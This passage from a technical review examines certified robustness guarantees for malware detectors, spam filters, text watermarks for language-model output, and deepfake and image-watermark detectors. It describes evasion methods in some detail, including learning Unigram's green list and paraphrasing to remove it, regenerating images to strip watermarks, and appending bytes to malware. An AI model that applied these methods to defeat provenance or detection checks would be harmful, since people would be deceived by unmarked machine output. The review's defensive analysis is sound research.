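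Gibert and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can defeat the vote by adding as much material as the original file contains, and detection fell sharply when they tried it. Their test files were no larger than 1 megabyte, so the 2.1-megabyte additions in the earlier tests would be larger than any change their certificates could cover. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* points out that most methods with guaranteed robustness assume a small change, while malware authors are limited mainly by the need to keep the program working. Chunk voting still makes attackers add much more than the few thousand bytes that defeated the ordinary networks in these tests.

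Saha and colleagues likewise found that their DRSM models had some resistance to attacks their proof doesn't cover. They tried nine attacks, some of which altered several parts of a file, and reported that even the weakest DRSM model was 26.5% to 87.9% more robust than MalConv, depending on the attack.

### A certificate over groups of features

In April 2026, Giri and colleagues proposed a certificate against metamorphic engines, which are programs that rewrite malware's code without changing what it does. Their detector converts each file into 2,381 numbers that describe properties such as its byte frequencies, text strings, headers and imports, and divides them into groups of about 50. It makes 50 copies of these numbers, sets a fifth of the groups in each copy to zero, adds Gaussian noise to a tenth of the remaining numbers, and classifies the file by a vote across the copies. The certified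 radius comes from Cohen and colleagues' formula for two classes.

This radius is an ℓ2 distance between lists of features and has no fixed relation to the number of bytes changed. At the noise level of σ = 0.3, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of just under 0.3. Unless the features have been rescaled, raising a count such as the number of strings by one moves the file a distance of 1, which is outside the certified radius.

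The paper's appendix nevertheless states that the verdict is guaranteed not to change, whatever transformations the rewriting engine performs. The proof does not limit how far a rewritten program can move. Giri and colleagues report that most rewritten files had a cosine similarity above 99% to the originals, but cosine similarity measures only the angle between two lists, not their length. Two lists of length 1,000 with a cosine similarity of 99% are about 141 apart.

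The proof also has a gap. Cohen and colleagues' formula assumes that noise is added to every input value. Here, each feature has a 20% chance of being zeroed and, if it isn't, a 10% chance of receiving noise, so it keeps its exact value in about 72% of the copies. A small change to that feature could in principle alter the vote in all those copies, so the formula does not establish the stated radius.

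The experiments provide little evidence about rewriting. When only the engine was used, the detection rate was 99.80% for the undefended detector and 99.86% for the smoothed one. The rates differed substantially only when Giri and colleagues also corrupted the feature lists at random. With 40% of the groups corrupted, the rates were 84.14% and 99.60%. But they had trained the smoothed detector on similar corruption, and a randomly corrupted list may not correspond to any program.

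### Accuracy, speed and false alarms

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained and compared 30 Windows malware detectors on the same 750,000-file collection, with part of it held back for testing. The F1 score falls with both missed malware and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The robustness score averages detection over attacks that change anything from a few bytes to several megabytes. The times below are derived from the benchmark's speed scores for detectors running without a graphics processor.

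| Detector | F1, test files | F1, files from 2019–2022 | Robustness | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| MalConv, fixed-size chunks | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| MalConv, RS-Del | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| BBDnn, fixed-size chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
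| BBDnn, RS-Del | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 3.0 |

The uncertified decision trees ranked first overall, followed by BBDnn, an uncertified network that reads raw bytes. Detectors that randomly delete or mask bytes ranked among the worst, mostly because they were slow. The times for RS-Del cover only a verdict, which used 100 copies of the file. A certificate needs about 4,000 copies, which would take over a minute per file at the same rate, so Ponte and colleagues left certified accuracy out of the benchmark. Better software might reduce this time. In Huang and colleagues' own timings, producing 1,000 shortened copies of a 1-megabyte file took about 9 to 10 seconds, while the network classified them all in less than a tenth of a second. Chunk voting does not add this delay.

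The benchmark does not isolate how many false alarms certification adds, because Ponte and colleagues set the other detectors to a false positive rate of 1% but left the certifiable ones at a simple majority vote. They did not adjust the certifiable detectors' output because doing so might invalidate the certificates. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in RS-Del by adjusting the network before the vote to set its false positive rate.

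The robustness scores look inconsistent with the detection rates above 90% that Gibert and colleagues measured for chunk voting because the two studies tested different ranges of changes. EXE-Bench includes additions of several megabytes, where a chunk certificate no longer applies and the added chunks can win the vote. Certification raised rather than lowered the scores of two other networks that had been very weak without it, though none of their certified versions scored above 0.19.

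The certifiable detectors also had an easier test, because Ponte and colleagues used only files they had optimised against other detectors. Attacking the certifiable detectors directly would have taken too much computation. BBDnn still scored higher than its certified versions. One likely reason is that BBDnn reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so much of the added material never reaches it.

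## Spam filters and detectors of machine-written text

A spammer can reword a message freely as long as readers still understand it, whereas an attacker who alters malware has to keep the program running. Certificates for spam detectors cover changes to a few features of an account or a few words of a message. A related proof sets an upper bound on how much a given number of edits can weaken a watermark in machine-written text. None of these guarantees covers thorough rewriting. In published tests, such rewriting removed the watermark from some texts, and from nearly all when the attacker had first learned which words the watermark favours.

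### Five properties for spam accounts

In their 2021 work on global properties, Chen and colleagues trained detectors for Twitter accounts that post spam and for spam links. The account detector uses 15 features, such as an account's age and its number of followers, and flags any account with a score of zero or more. Chen and colleagues classed eight of the features as "low-cost", meaning that a spammer can change them with trivial effort. They form four pairs, describing the profile, the number of tweets, the links in those tweets and the mentions of other users.

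They then required the detector to satisfy five properties for every possible account:

- Monotonicity: the score never falls when an account follows more people or posts a larger share of links, and never rises when the account is older or has more followers.
- Stability: changing one low-cost feature, by any amount, moves the score by at most 8.
- High confidence: if the detector flags an account with at least 98% confidence, changing one low-cost feature cannot reverse the verdict.
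- Redundancy: a verdict with 98% confidence also survives any changes within one of the four pairs.
- Small neighbourhood: changing every feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation moves the score by at most 5.

Stability and small neighbourhood each protect only verdicts made with very high confidence. Under the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, 98% confidence corresponds to a score of about 3.9. A drop of 8 would reverse that verdict, so stability alone protects only accounts flagged with about 99.97% confidence or more. Small neighbourhood alone protects only those flagged with about 99.3% confidence or more.

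Redundancy has a more practical gap. The study describes changing the number of tweets and changing the share of links as trivial, but a spammer who does both alters two pairs at once. None of the five properties then guarantees that a verdict made with 98% confidence will stay the same.

### Training by counterexample

The detector is a list of rules, each with a value, and an account's score is the sum of the values of the rules it satisfies. An invented detector with three rules shows how the training works:

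| Rule | Value |
|---|---|
| Links in under half of tweets | −2 |
| Links in at least half of tweets, follows fewer than 1,000 people | +1.5 |
| Links in at least half of tweets, follows 1,000 people or more | +0.8 |

Following more people should never lower the score, but here it does. Training repairs the fault in a loop:

1. The verifier looks for two accounts that differ only in how many people they follow and that break the property. It might find an account with links in 60% of its tweets that follows 500 people and scores 1.5, and an otherwise identical account that follows 2,000 and scores 0.8.
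2. The program turns this counterexample into a constraint: the second rule's value must not exceed the third's. The constraint covers every pair of accounts that satisfies the same two rules.
3. The program retrains the detector for one pass through the data. Whenever a training step breaks the constraint, it moves the values to the nearest ones that obey it. For 1.5 and 0.8, these are 1.15 and 1.15.
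4. The verifier searches again, and the loop repeats until it finds no violation.

The verifier expresses the rules for both accounts as equations and inequalities whose variables are each zero or one, then uses a solver to search for any combination of values that breaks the property. If the solver establishes that no such combination exists, this last search proves that the property holds for all inputs. The program then adds more rules to improve accuracy and starts the loop again.

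The loop took a median of 29 hours to train a verified detector for accounts and three days for links, while an ordinary detector took about a minute. Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks on attack examples aimed at the same properties, without proving that the networks satisfied them. A search found that every network for spam links violated every property.

### What the properties cost

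These are the results on 4,000 test accounts. The first two detectors are built from decision trees, and the others come from the loop described above.

| Detector | Spam accounts caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No verified properties | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Monotonic decision trees | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Stability | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| High confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
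| Redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% |
| Small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% |
| All five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% |

With all five properties, the share of spam accounts the detector missed rose by 5.4 percentage points, from 13.0% to 18.4%, an increase of about two fifths. Part of this loss comes from the training method. For monotonicity alone, the specialised decision trees lost only 0.3 points, while the general method lost 3.8.

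The high-confidence property reduced the share of spam links caught from 99.0% to 97.6% and raised the false positive rate from 1.5% to 5.4%. A simpler defence, ignoring every feature that spammers can change cheaply, caught only 79.9% of spam links. The high-confidence property lets the detector use those features but prevents any one of them from overturning a confident classification.

### The price of looking legitimate

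The proofs do not establish whether a feature is cheap or expensive to change. Chen and colleagues judged this partly from 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for accounts with longer names and $148 where the seller did not state the length. Asking prices also rose with the number of followers, across tiers from 500 to 250,000.

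Under the monotonicity property, gaining followers can never raise an account's suspicion score. A spammer who buys followers can therefore evade the detector without violating any guarantee. Chen and colleagues accept this because they expect the purchase to be expensive. If followers became cheap, the proof would still hold, but evading the detector this way would no longer cost the spammer much.

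The survey supports that expectation only in part. It covered the prices of whole accounts, but a spammer could also add followers to an existing account, which Chen and colleagues call expensive without reporting a price. The figures are average asking prices on one forum and do not show how prices have changed since 2021. An operator would have to repeat the survey regularly to know whether the properties still make evasion expensive. The accounts used for training are even older, from a collection published in 2011. The properties also hold for new accounts, but they do not ensure that the detector recognises new kinds of spam.

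### Certificates for words and characters

A filter that classifies messages by their text needs a certificate that covers changes to that text. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes how researchers adapted interval bound propagation to word substitutions in 2019. A text classifier first converts each word into a list of numbers. Suppose that "free" becomes (0.2, 0.9) and its synonym "complimentary" becomes (0.3, 0.7). Whichever word the spammer uses, the first number lies between 0.2 and 0.3 and the second between 0.7 and 0.9. Interval bound propagation carries the ranges for all the words through the network together. If each of 12 words has five permitted forms, one calculation covers about 244 million messages.

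The lists of synonyms have to be short, because if any word could replace any other, the ranges would include every message of the same length and no useful certificate would be possible. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of words, so it does not cover insertions or deletions. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word puts a message outside a substitution certificate.

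CERT-ED removes this limit by applying the random deletion of RS-Del, the malware detector described above, to words instead of bytes. Its certificate covers any mixture of inserted, deleted and substituted words up to a fixed total. Huang and colleagues tested it on a public collection of emails averaging 228 words. With 90% of the words deleted from each copy, the filter's accuracy was 97.81%, compared with 98.02% for an uncertified model. The median certified radius was 6 words.

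That is also the largest radius possible at this deletion rate. RS-Del's formula for a unanimous vote gives log 0.5 / log 0.9, or about 6.6, which rounds down to 6. More agreement among the copies therefore could not increase the typical email's radius. Deleting 95% of the words would raise the limit to 13, but would leave the filter with even less of each message to classify.

A radius of 6 is enough to stop some real attacks. In one example, an attack program got a spam message past an uncertified model by inserting two words. CERT-ED still classified the altered message as spam, with a certified radius of 3, so its certificate also covered the original message. The certified set for a typical email contains at least 10³⁸ different texts, but most would be nonsense, and all share nearly all of their words with the email.

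Certificates for single-character edits are smaller. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapt the Lipschitz certificates described above for images to text, by limiting how much inserting, deleting or substituting one character can change a classifier's scores. Their best model for sorting news articles by topic classified 74.8% of unaltered articles correctly. It classified 38.8% correctly with a certificate against one edit, and 13.9% with a certificate against two. Results were much better for detecting fake news, at up to 91.3% and 75.3%, but those tests used only 50 articles.

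The method checks an article in a fraction of a second, whereas trying every one-character change could require running the classifier on more than 85,000 variants. But it works only for simple convolutional networks, not for transformers, the design behind modern language models. The tests did not include spam.

### Rewording a message

Edit distance is a poor measure of how much a reader would notice. Replacing "buy" with "purchase" changes one word but seven characters, so it falls within a typical CERT-ED certificate and far outside a certificate for two characters. Rewording a whole sentence falls outside both. "You have won a free cruise. Reply today to claim your prize" and "A complimentary cruise is yours if you answer before midnight" make the same offer, but they are 11 word edits apart, although the first has only 12 words. There are usually many ways to say the same thing, so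 a spammer has little reason to stay within six words of an earlier message.

No outside team appears to have published a bypass of a certified spam filter. Most of the direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who attacked CERT-ED and another certified defence, RanMASK, which hides words instead of deleting them. They ran five attacks on five collections of text, both directly and by transferring altered texts from another model. CERT-ED was more robust in 38 of the 50 comparisons. Its advantage was less consistent against attacks that insert or delete words, even though its certificate covers such changes and RanMASK's does not. The results do not show how either defence would perform against someone who rewrites whole messages.

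The rest of the evidence is indirect. Fleshman and colleagues evaded uncertified spam filters by adding a few harmless words, and their non-negative filters resisted that attack, but neither result concerns rewording. The certificates are too small to cover a thorough rewrite. The filter might still recognise the rewritten message, just as RS-Del caught some malware that had been changed far more than its certificate allowed. Experiments on machine-written text give better evidence of how rewriting can affect a certified detector.

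### A watermark with an edit bound

Some detectors of machine-written text look for statistical patterns in the writing. Others look for a watermark, a pattern that the operator of a language model adds on purpose. An attacker evades a watermark detector by changing the text until the detector classifies it as unmarked.

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, proposed a simple watermark called Unigram. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Unigram uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, and then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose green tokens. The detector counts the green tokens in a text of n tokens and calculates

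z = (green tokens − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)),

where γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. Ordinary text should score near zero. If z exceeds a threshold, the detector declares the text watermarked.

The theorem states that η insertions, deletions or replacements can lower the score by at most

max{(1 + γ/2)η/√n, (1 − γ/2)η/√(n − η)}.

For example, in a 200-token text with γ = 0.5, an initial score of 10 and a threshold of 4, the first term is larger, so each edit lowers the score by at most 1.25/√200, or about 0.088. The score can fall by 6 before it reaches the threshold, so the printed bound guarantees that the text is still detected after up to 67 edits.

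That figure is too high. With these settings, ordinary text has about 100 green tokens, and each additional one raises the score by about 0.141. A score of 10 therefore means about 171 green tokens. Replacing 43 of them with red tokens leaves 128 and a score of 3.96, which is below the threshold.

The proof mistakenly omits the factor √(γ(1 − γ)) from the denominator of the score. For γ = 0.5 this factor is 0.5, so the real score can fall twice as fast as the printed bound allows. The corrected bound guarantees robustness to 33 edits. The exact limit in this example is 42, because replacing green tokens with red ones lowers the score more than any other kind of edit. The watermark is still provably robust to editing about a fifth of the text, but not a third.

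Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit on the false positive rate, but it is too loose to use on short texts. Even if all 200 tokens were different, guaranteeing a false positive rate of at most 1% would require a threshold of about 45, while a text made up entirely of green tokens scores only 14.1. In practice, researchers set the threshold by testing the detector on unwatermarked text. Zhao and colleagues had no false positives at a threshold of 6.

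### Paraphrasing the whole text

The edit bound holds even against an attacker who knows the green list, but that knowledge reduces the number of edits needed. In the example, an attacker who knows the list needs 43 replacements, while one who replaces tokens at random with others that are equally likely to be green or red would need about 120 on average. A paraphrase by someone who has never seen the list is similar to random replacement, except that it usually keeps some of the original words.

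Zhao and colleagues had several programs paraphrase or summarise watermarked texts. They compared Unigram with an earlier watermark by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The earlier watermark chooses a new green list for each token based on the text before it, so changing one token can also spoil the count for the tokens that follow. The table shows the share of rewritten texts that each detector still caught at a false positive rate of 1%. Both detectors caught every text before rewriting.

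| Rewritten by | Unigram, encyclopedia text | Earlier watermark, encyclopedia text | Unigram, answers to questions | Earlier watermark, answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86.6% | 56.5% | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| DIPPER, less varied | 72.9% | 38.6% | 63.9% | 37.2% |
| DIPPER, more varied | 77.7% | 49.0% | 69.3% | 43.2% |
| BART (summaries) | 59.0% | 34.2% | 65.6% | 45.7% |

Unigram did better in every case but still missed between 13% and 56% of the rewritten texts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase can require many edits while keeping the meaning, and they make no theoretical claim about paraphrasing.

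### Learning the watermark

Unigram always favours the same set of tokens, called the green list, so an attacker can estimate the list from watermarked text. Zhao and colleagues tested this weakness and considered it hard to exploit. They collected 700,000 tokens of watermarked text, estimated the green list and replaced green words with red synonyms from a dictionary. The detector's AUC, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 1.00 to between 0.93 and 0.94 when they used ordinary English text for comparison. When they used the true list instead of an estimate, the AUC fell to 0.84. The replacements also made the writing much less natural.

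A better attack led to the opposite conclusion. Rastogi and Pruthi (2024), in *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks*, needed only about 200,000 tokens, equal to a thousand texts of 200 tokens, to estimate the list well. They then combined this estimate with a paraphrasing model. They also attacked SIR, a watermark whose green list is supposed to change with the meaning of the preceding text. These are the shares of 200-token texts detected at a false positive rate of 1%:

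| Attack | Unigram | SIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 93.3% |
| Light paraphrase | 88.7% | 45.5% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 62.8% | 24.0% |
| Light paraphrase, list learned | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| Heavy paraphrase, list learned | 0.2% | 3.8% |

After the strongest attack, Unigram's detector flagged machine-written text less often than it flagged human writing. The typical text rewritten by this attack scored just above the level of automatically measured similarity at which earlier researchers considered the meaning preserved. Text rewritten by the lighter attack scored clearly higher.

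SIR changes its lists to prevent this kind of learning, but Rastogi and Pruthi found that the lists varied as intended on text like SIR's training data and stayed much the same on other text. A newer design, Adaptive Text Watermark, held up much better, with detection falling by about 10%.

These results are consistent with the corrected edit bound, which doesn't cover so many changes. But they show that a watermark's resistance to paraphrasing by someone who knows nothing about it poorly predicts its resistance to an adaptive adversary. *SemStamp* (2023), which proposes a rival watermark, points out that anyone able to query Unigram's detector often enough could recover the whole green list. Zhao and colleagues suggest changing the list from time to time, which would limit how long a recovered list stays useful.

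### Watermarks that resist learning

Golowich and Moitra (2025), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, prove that a watermark can survive insertions, deletions and substitutions in a constant fraction of the text and still be "undetectable" without the secret key. This means that no efficient program without the key can tell the model's watermarked output from its ordinary output, however many samples it collects. An attack like Rastogi and Pruthi's depends on finding such a difference, so it should fail against this watermark.

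The proof relies on a standard type of cryptographic assumption and on the model having enough freedom in its choice of words. It also requires a vocabulary that grows with the desired level of security. Golowich and Moitra suggest that grouping tokens together could help meet this requirement in practice, but their work is theoretical and they leave a version for small vocabularies to future research. Undetectability also covers only what an attacker can learn from the model's output, not from repeated queries to the detector.

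Paraphrasing can still change a larger fraction of a text than the guarantee covers. Golowich and Moitra aim their guarantee mainly at people who edit a text to improve it, or who have little time or money to spend on removing a watermark, such as a student with an essay due. They note that a more determined attacker could train a language model that has no watermark.

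## Deepfake detectors and certified image watermarks

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording that AI has generated or altered to seem real. Some detectors look for traces that the generator left by accident, such as unusual textures, while others look for a watermark that the generator's operator added, like the text watermarks above. One image watermark, published in 2024, has a certificate against removal and forgery, but the certificate covers only changes far smaller than those made by known removal attacks. The guarantees published in 2026 for detectors that look for traces are weaker, because they only bound how often a detector errs on randomly drawn inputs or under one chosen attack.

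Most of the attack evidence concerns uncertified systems (twenty trace detectors and twelve watermarks). The evidence on the certified watermark comes from four attacks that its own designers ran.

### A watermark with a certificate

*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) builds on an existing watermark called HiDDeN. One neural network hides a string of 30 bits in an AI-generated image, and a second network, the decoder, reads 30 bits from any image. The detector classifies an image as watermarked if at least 25 of the 30 decoded bits (83%) match the hidden string. An unmarked image should match about 15 by chance.

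An attacker may want to remove the watermark so that a fake passes as a photograph, or to forge one on a real photograph so that people dismiss it as fake. The threat model allows the attacker to know the hidden string, both networks and the whole detection procedure. It limits only the ℓ2 size, R, of the attacker's change to the image.

The certificate adapts randomized smoothing. The detector reads the watermark from 10,000 noisy copies of the image and uses the median share of matching bits. For any change smaller than R, this median stays between two limits:

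- **Lower limit:** the share of matching bits at the Φ(−R/σ) quantile of the noisy copies.
- **Upper limit:** the share of matching bits at the Φ(R/σ) quantile.

The main experiments use a noise level σ of 0.1, and Φ is again the normal distribution function. For R = 0.1, the limits are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. If 16% of a watermarked image's noisy copies match fewer than 27 bits, a change of size 0.1 can raise that share to at most 50%, as in ordinary randomized smoothing. At least half the copies of the altered image therefore still match 27 bits or more, and the watermark remains detectable. The upper limit works the same way for forgery. If 84% of an unmarked photograph's copies match at most 20 bits, no change smaller than 0.1 can bring the median up to 25.

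Unlike a malware scanner, the operator has the watermarked image before anyone else does, knows that the watermark is genuine, and can compute this certificate before releasing the image. Certificate spoofing depends on a wrong label at the centre of the certified set, so it is not a concern for watermark removal. The operator does not have this advantage against forgery, because it never sees most of the real photographs that an attacker might use.

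Jiang and colleagues tested the scheme on 1,000 watermarked images from each of three generators (Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E) and on equal numbers of images not made by AI. They plotted two certified error rates against R. The certified false negative rate is the share of watermarked images whose lower limit falls below the detection threshold, and the certified false positive rate is the share of unmarked images whose upper limit reaches it. Training the two networks with noise greatly reduced the certified false negative rate and slightly reduced the certified false positive rate. Lowering the detection threshold reduced certified false negatives but increased certified false positives. Too little noise gave weak limits, while too much prevented the decoder from reading the watermark.

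They also compared the median with two other designs, one that votes on each bit separately and one that treats the bits set to 1 as a set of labels. The median gave lower certified error rates. They attribute this to correlations between the bits, which a measure over the whole string captures better.

### The size of the certified changes

As in ordinary randomized smoothing, the number of noisy copies limits the certified radius. With 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the radius cannot exceed about 0.32, even if every copy gives a perfect reading.

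The test images are 128 by 128 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an invisible change of one brightness step in every value has an ℓ2 size of 0.87, more than twice the largest possible certified radius.

More noisy copies or stronger noise could raise that limit, but the watermark itself also limits the certified radius. Let Δ be the ℓ2 distance between the watermarked image and the unmarked original. A change of size Δ can restore the original, so the radius of any certificate against removal must be smaller than Δ. If the original also has a certificate against forgery, the two radii together cannot exceed Δ, because an image within both would have to be classified as both watermarked and unmarked. Making a watermark less visible by reducing Δ therefore lowers the largest radius that can be certified.

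The smoothed watermark also resisted some changes outside its certified set. When Jiang and colleagues compressed images with JPEG at quality settings from 99 down to 20, the smoothed detector missed almost no watermarks, while the ordinary one missed up to 25%. An attack that repeatedly queried the detector always succeeded eventually, but needed larger changes against the smoothed version. The other two attacks used the decoder's parameters, and one also accounted for the smoothing. Both succeeded less often against the smoothed version once the changes were large enough for the attacks to work at all. These tests used 100 noisy copies instead of 10,000 to save computation.

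### Removing a watermark by regenerating the image

*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied a more powerful way to remove watermarks, called regeneration. The attack adds random noise to an image or to a compressed representation of it, then uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean picture. The noise hides the watermark, and the model restores what a picture of that kind normally looks like, without the watermark. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the watermark or have access to its detector.

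Like randomized smoothing, the proof relies on the fact that Gaussian noise makes two nearby images hard to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues apply this to the watermarked image and its unmarked original, which are close together because the watermark is meant to be invisible. Once the noise has made the two nearly indistinguishable, nothing computed from the noisy versions can make them easier to tell apart, including the reconstructed picture and the output of any existing or future detector.

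The theorem puts a lower limit on the share of regenerated watermarked images that a detector misses:

miss rate ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate) − LΔ/σ).

Δ is the size of the watermark, σ is the amount of noise added to each value, and L measures how much the compressed representation enlarges or shrinks the watermark. If the attacker adds noise directly to the pixels, L is 1. If a detector has a false positive rate of 1%, noise with σ = LΔ guarantees that the detector misses at least 91% of regenerated images. Half as much noise guarantees that it misses at least 63%, and a quarter as much guarantees about 5%.

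A second theorem shows that if the generative model can restore a noisy version of the unmarked original, it will usually restore a noisy version of the watermarked one about as well, so the attacker does not have to ruin the picture.

In experiments on 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated images, regeneration removed three watermarks (DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and SSL) from over 99% of images. It removed a fourth, StegaStamp, which changes the picture more visibly, only with heavy noise. For RivaGAN, regeneration removed 98% of watermarks while keeping the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) above 30, where higher values mean that two images match more closely.

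### How much of this the theorem explains

The experimental results are much stronger than the theorem alone would predict. In the formula, σ is the noise on each single value, while Δ is the size of the whole watermark. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023) reports an average size of 4.19 for RivaGAN watermarks, on a scale where each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. An attacker adding noise to the pixels would need σ = 4.19, about four times the difference between black and white, for the 91% guarantee. With σ = 0.5, which already obscures much of a picture, the guaranteed miss rate is practically zero.

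A representation that shrinks the watermark would strengthen the guarantee. Zhao and colleagues report that the representations they used shrink it substantially. Saberi and colleagues, using a different encoder, found that three of four faint watermarks were larger after encoding. The evidence for high removal rates is therefore mainly experimental. Real detectors test for particular patterns and fail long before the watermark information is provably gone.

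Saberi and colleagues proved a similar bound and ran their own regeneration tests on 100 ImageNet images. The table shows the AUC of each watermark's detector after regeneration with moderate noise (random guessing gives 0.5).

| Watermark | Average ℓ2 size | AUC after regeneration |
|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 0.62 |
| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | 0.56 |
| DwtDct | 5.59 | 0.54 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.26 | 0.64 |
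| StegaStamp | 17.40 | 0.97 |
| Tree-Ring | 117.58 | 0.98 |

With heavier noise, the AUC fell to 0.78 for StegaStamp but only to 0.93 for Tree-Ring. At that noise level, the attack sometimes altered the pictures too much for practical use.

### Regeneration and the certified watermark

Regeneration does not contradict the certificate, because it changes an image far more than the certificate covers. For a 128 by 128 pixel image, a PSNR of 30 corresponds to an ℓ2 change of about 7, which is 22 times the largest radius that can be certified for the watermark. In the tests with moderate noise, the PSNR between watermarked and regenerated images was about 26 for most watermarks, which corresponds to an ℓ2 change of about 11 at that size.

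Jiang and colleagues list regeneration among the known removal attacks, but it was not one of the four they tried. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Saberi and colleagues tested the certified scheme, so none of the three papers shows whether it would withstand regeneration.

The other results do not settle whether regeneration would remove the certified watermark. The certified scheme's marked images averaged 0.94 in structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. The three watermarks that regeneration removed almost completely scored about 0.98 on photographs, and StegaStamp, which partly withstood it, scored 0.91. The certified watermark's score falls between these, and training with noise may also have made it harder to remove. The certificate does not cover changes of this size.

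### Watermarks in the content of the picture

Tree-Ring resists regeneration because it influences the content of the image as it is generated, instead of adding a faint pattern afterwards. A watermarked image may look different from the one the generator would otherwise have made, but it still fits the prompt. Zhao and colleagues recommended such watermarks as an alternative to invisible ones.

The recommendation did not hold up against a different attack. Saberi and colleagues trained a classifier to separate watermarked from unmarked pictures, then searched for small changes that would fool it. The changes also fooled the real detector, to which the attack had no access. Changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 lowered Tree-Ring's AUC to 0.14, so its detector usually rated unmarked pictures as more likely to carry the watermark than marked ones. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, such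 a change has an ℓ2 size of at most 3.5, while the watermark's is about 118. A large Δ allows a large certified radius but does not guarantee one.

Later watermarks of the same type have similar weaknesses. In *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026) applied a published removal attack to four of them, and the AUC of each detector fell below 0.1. A forgery attack that used a single leaked watermarked image made the detectors accept unmarked pictures as watermarked almost every time. In both cases the attacker knew neither the generator's parameters nor the watermarking method.

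Zhu and colleagues propose a watermark whose position and timing vary with the content of each picture. It did better against six published attacks, but it has no certificate. Their explanation of its robustness also depends on the attacker making wrong assumptions about the design, which an adaptive adversary would not make. Jiang and colleagues leave to future work the certification of watermarks that do not use bit strings.

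### Trace detectors under attack

Watermarks help only when the generator's operator adds them, and anyone can run an open generator without adding them. Detectors that look for traces of generation do not need the operator's cooperation. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty such detectors, none of them certified. Without any attack, the accuracy of the best available detector fell from 99.5% on generators released in 2022 to 76% on those released in 2026.

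For the attack tests, they used 1,000 generated and 1,000 real images, choosing generators that had not supplied the detectors' training data. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. It altered only images that the detector had classified correctly, so it could only lower accuracy. Twelve detectors fell to 0% accuracy and none kept more than 1.75%. These are the results for eight of the twenty:

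| Detector | Fakes caught before attack | Real images passed before attack | Fakes caught after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAID | 91.7% | 94.8% | 0% |
| AEROBLADE | 77.8% | 77.8% | 0% |
| D3 | 73.6% | 94.2% | 2.4% |
| SICA | 71.6% | 92.4% | 0% |
| WaRPAD | 68.9% | 68.9% | 1.5% |
| PROBE | 53.9% | 99.0% | 0% |
| FIRE | 99.8% | 0% | 0.1% |
| UFD | 0.1% | 97.4% | 0% |

FIRE and UFD were useless at their standard settings even before the attack, because FIRE labeled every real image fake and UFD labeled nearly every image real. Seven other detectors had almost the same fault as UFD and detected only 0.1% to 5.5% of fakes. The drop in the better detectors' performance is more informative. OmniAID detected over 90% of fakes before the attack and none after it.

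An ℓ2 certificate would be of little use against this attack because of the distance mismatch described earlier. Changing every value in these 512-by-512-pixel images by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 27.8, far beyond the radii that randomized smoothing can certify.

### A limit on robust detection

Better generators make robust detection harder in principle as well as in practice. Saberi and colleagues call a detector (σ, α)-robust if its verdict stays the same with probability at least 1 − α when someone adds noise of size σ. The noise applies to whatever representation of the image the detector uses. Let W be the distance between the population of real images and the population of fakes in that representation. It is the average distance that one would have to move real images to turn the first population into the second, choosing the most economical pairing. The theorem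 then limits the detector's AUC:

AUC ≤ (ψ − ψ²/2)/(1 − α) + (1 + 2α − 2α²)/(2(1 − α)), where ψ = 2Φ(W/(2σ)) − 1.

With α = 1%, the formula gives these limits:

| Distance between real and fake | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|
| W = 3σ | no limit |
| W = 2σ | 0.97 |
| W = σ | 0.83 |
| W = σ/2 | 0.69 |

The reasoning resembles the proof about watermarks. If the distance W between real and fake images is small compared with the noise, their noisy versions overlap. A detector whose verdict stays the same under noise must then give many real and fake images the same verdict, so it misclassifies some of them. As generators improve, W shrinks, and a detector must either tolerate less noise or make more errors.

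This also limits certificates from randomized smoothing, which have a large radius only when nearly all noisy copies of an image get the same label. If W is small, a certified detector cannot be highly accurate while also using strong noise and giving nearly all noisy copies of each image the same label.

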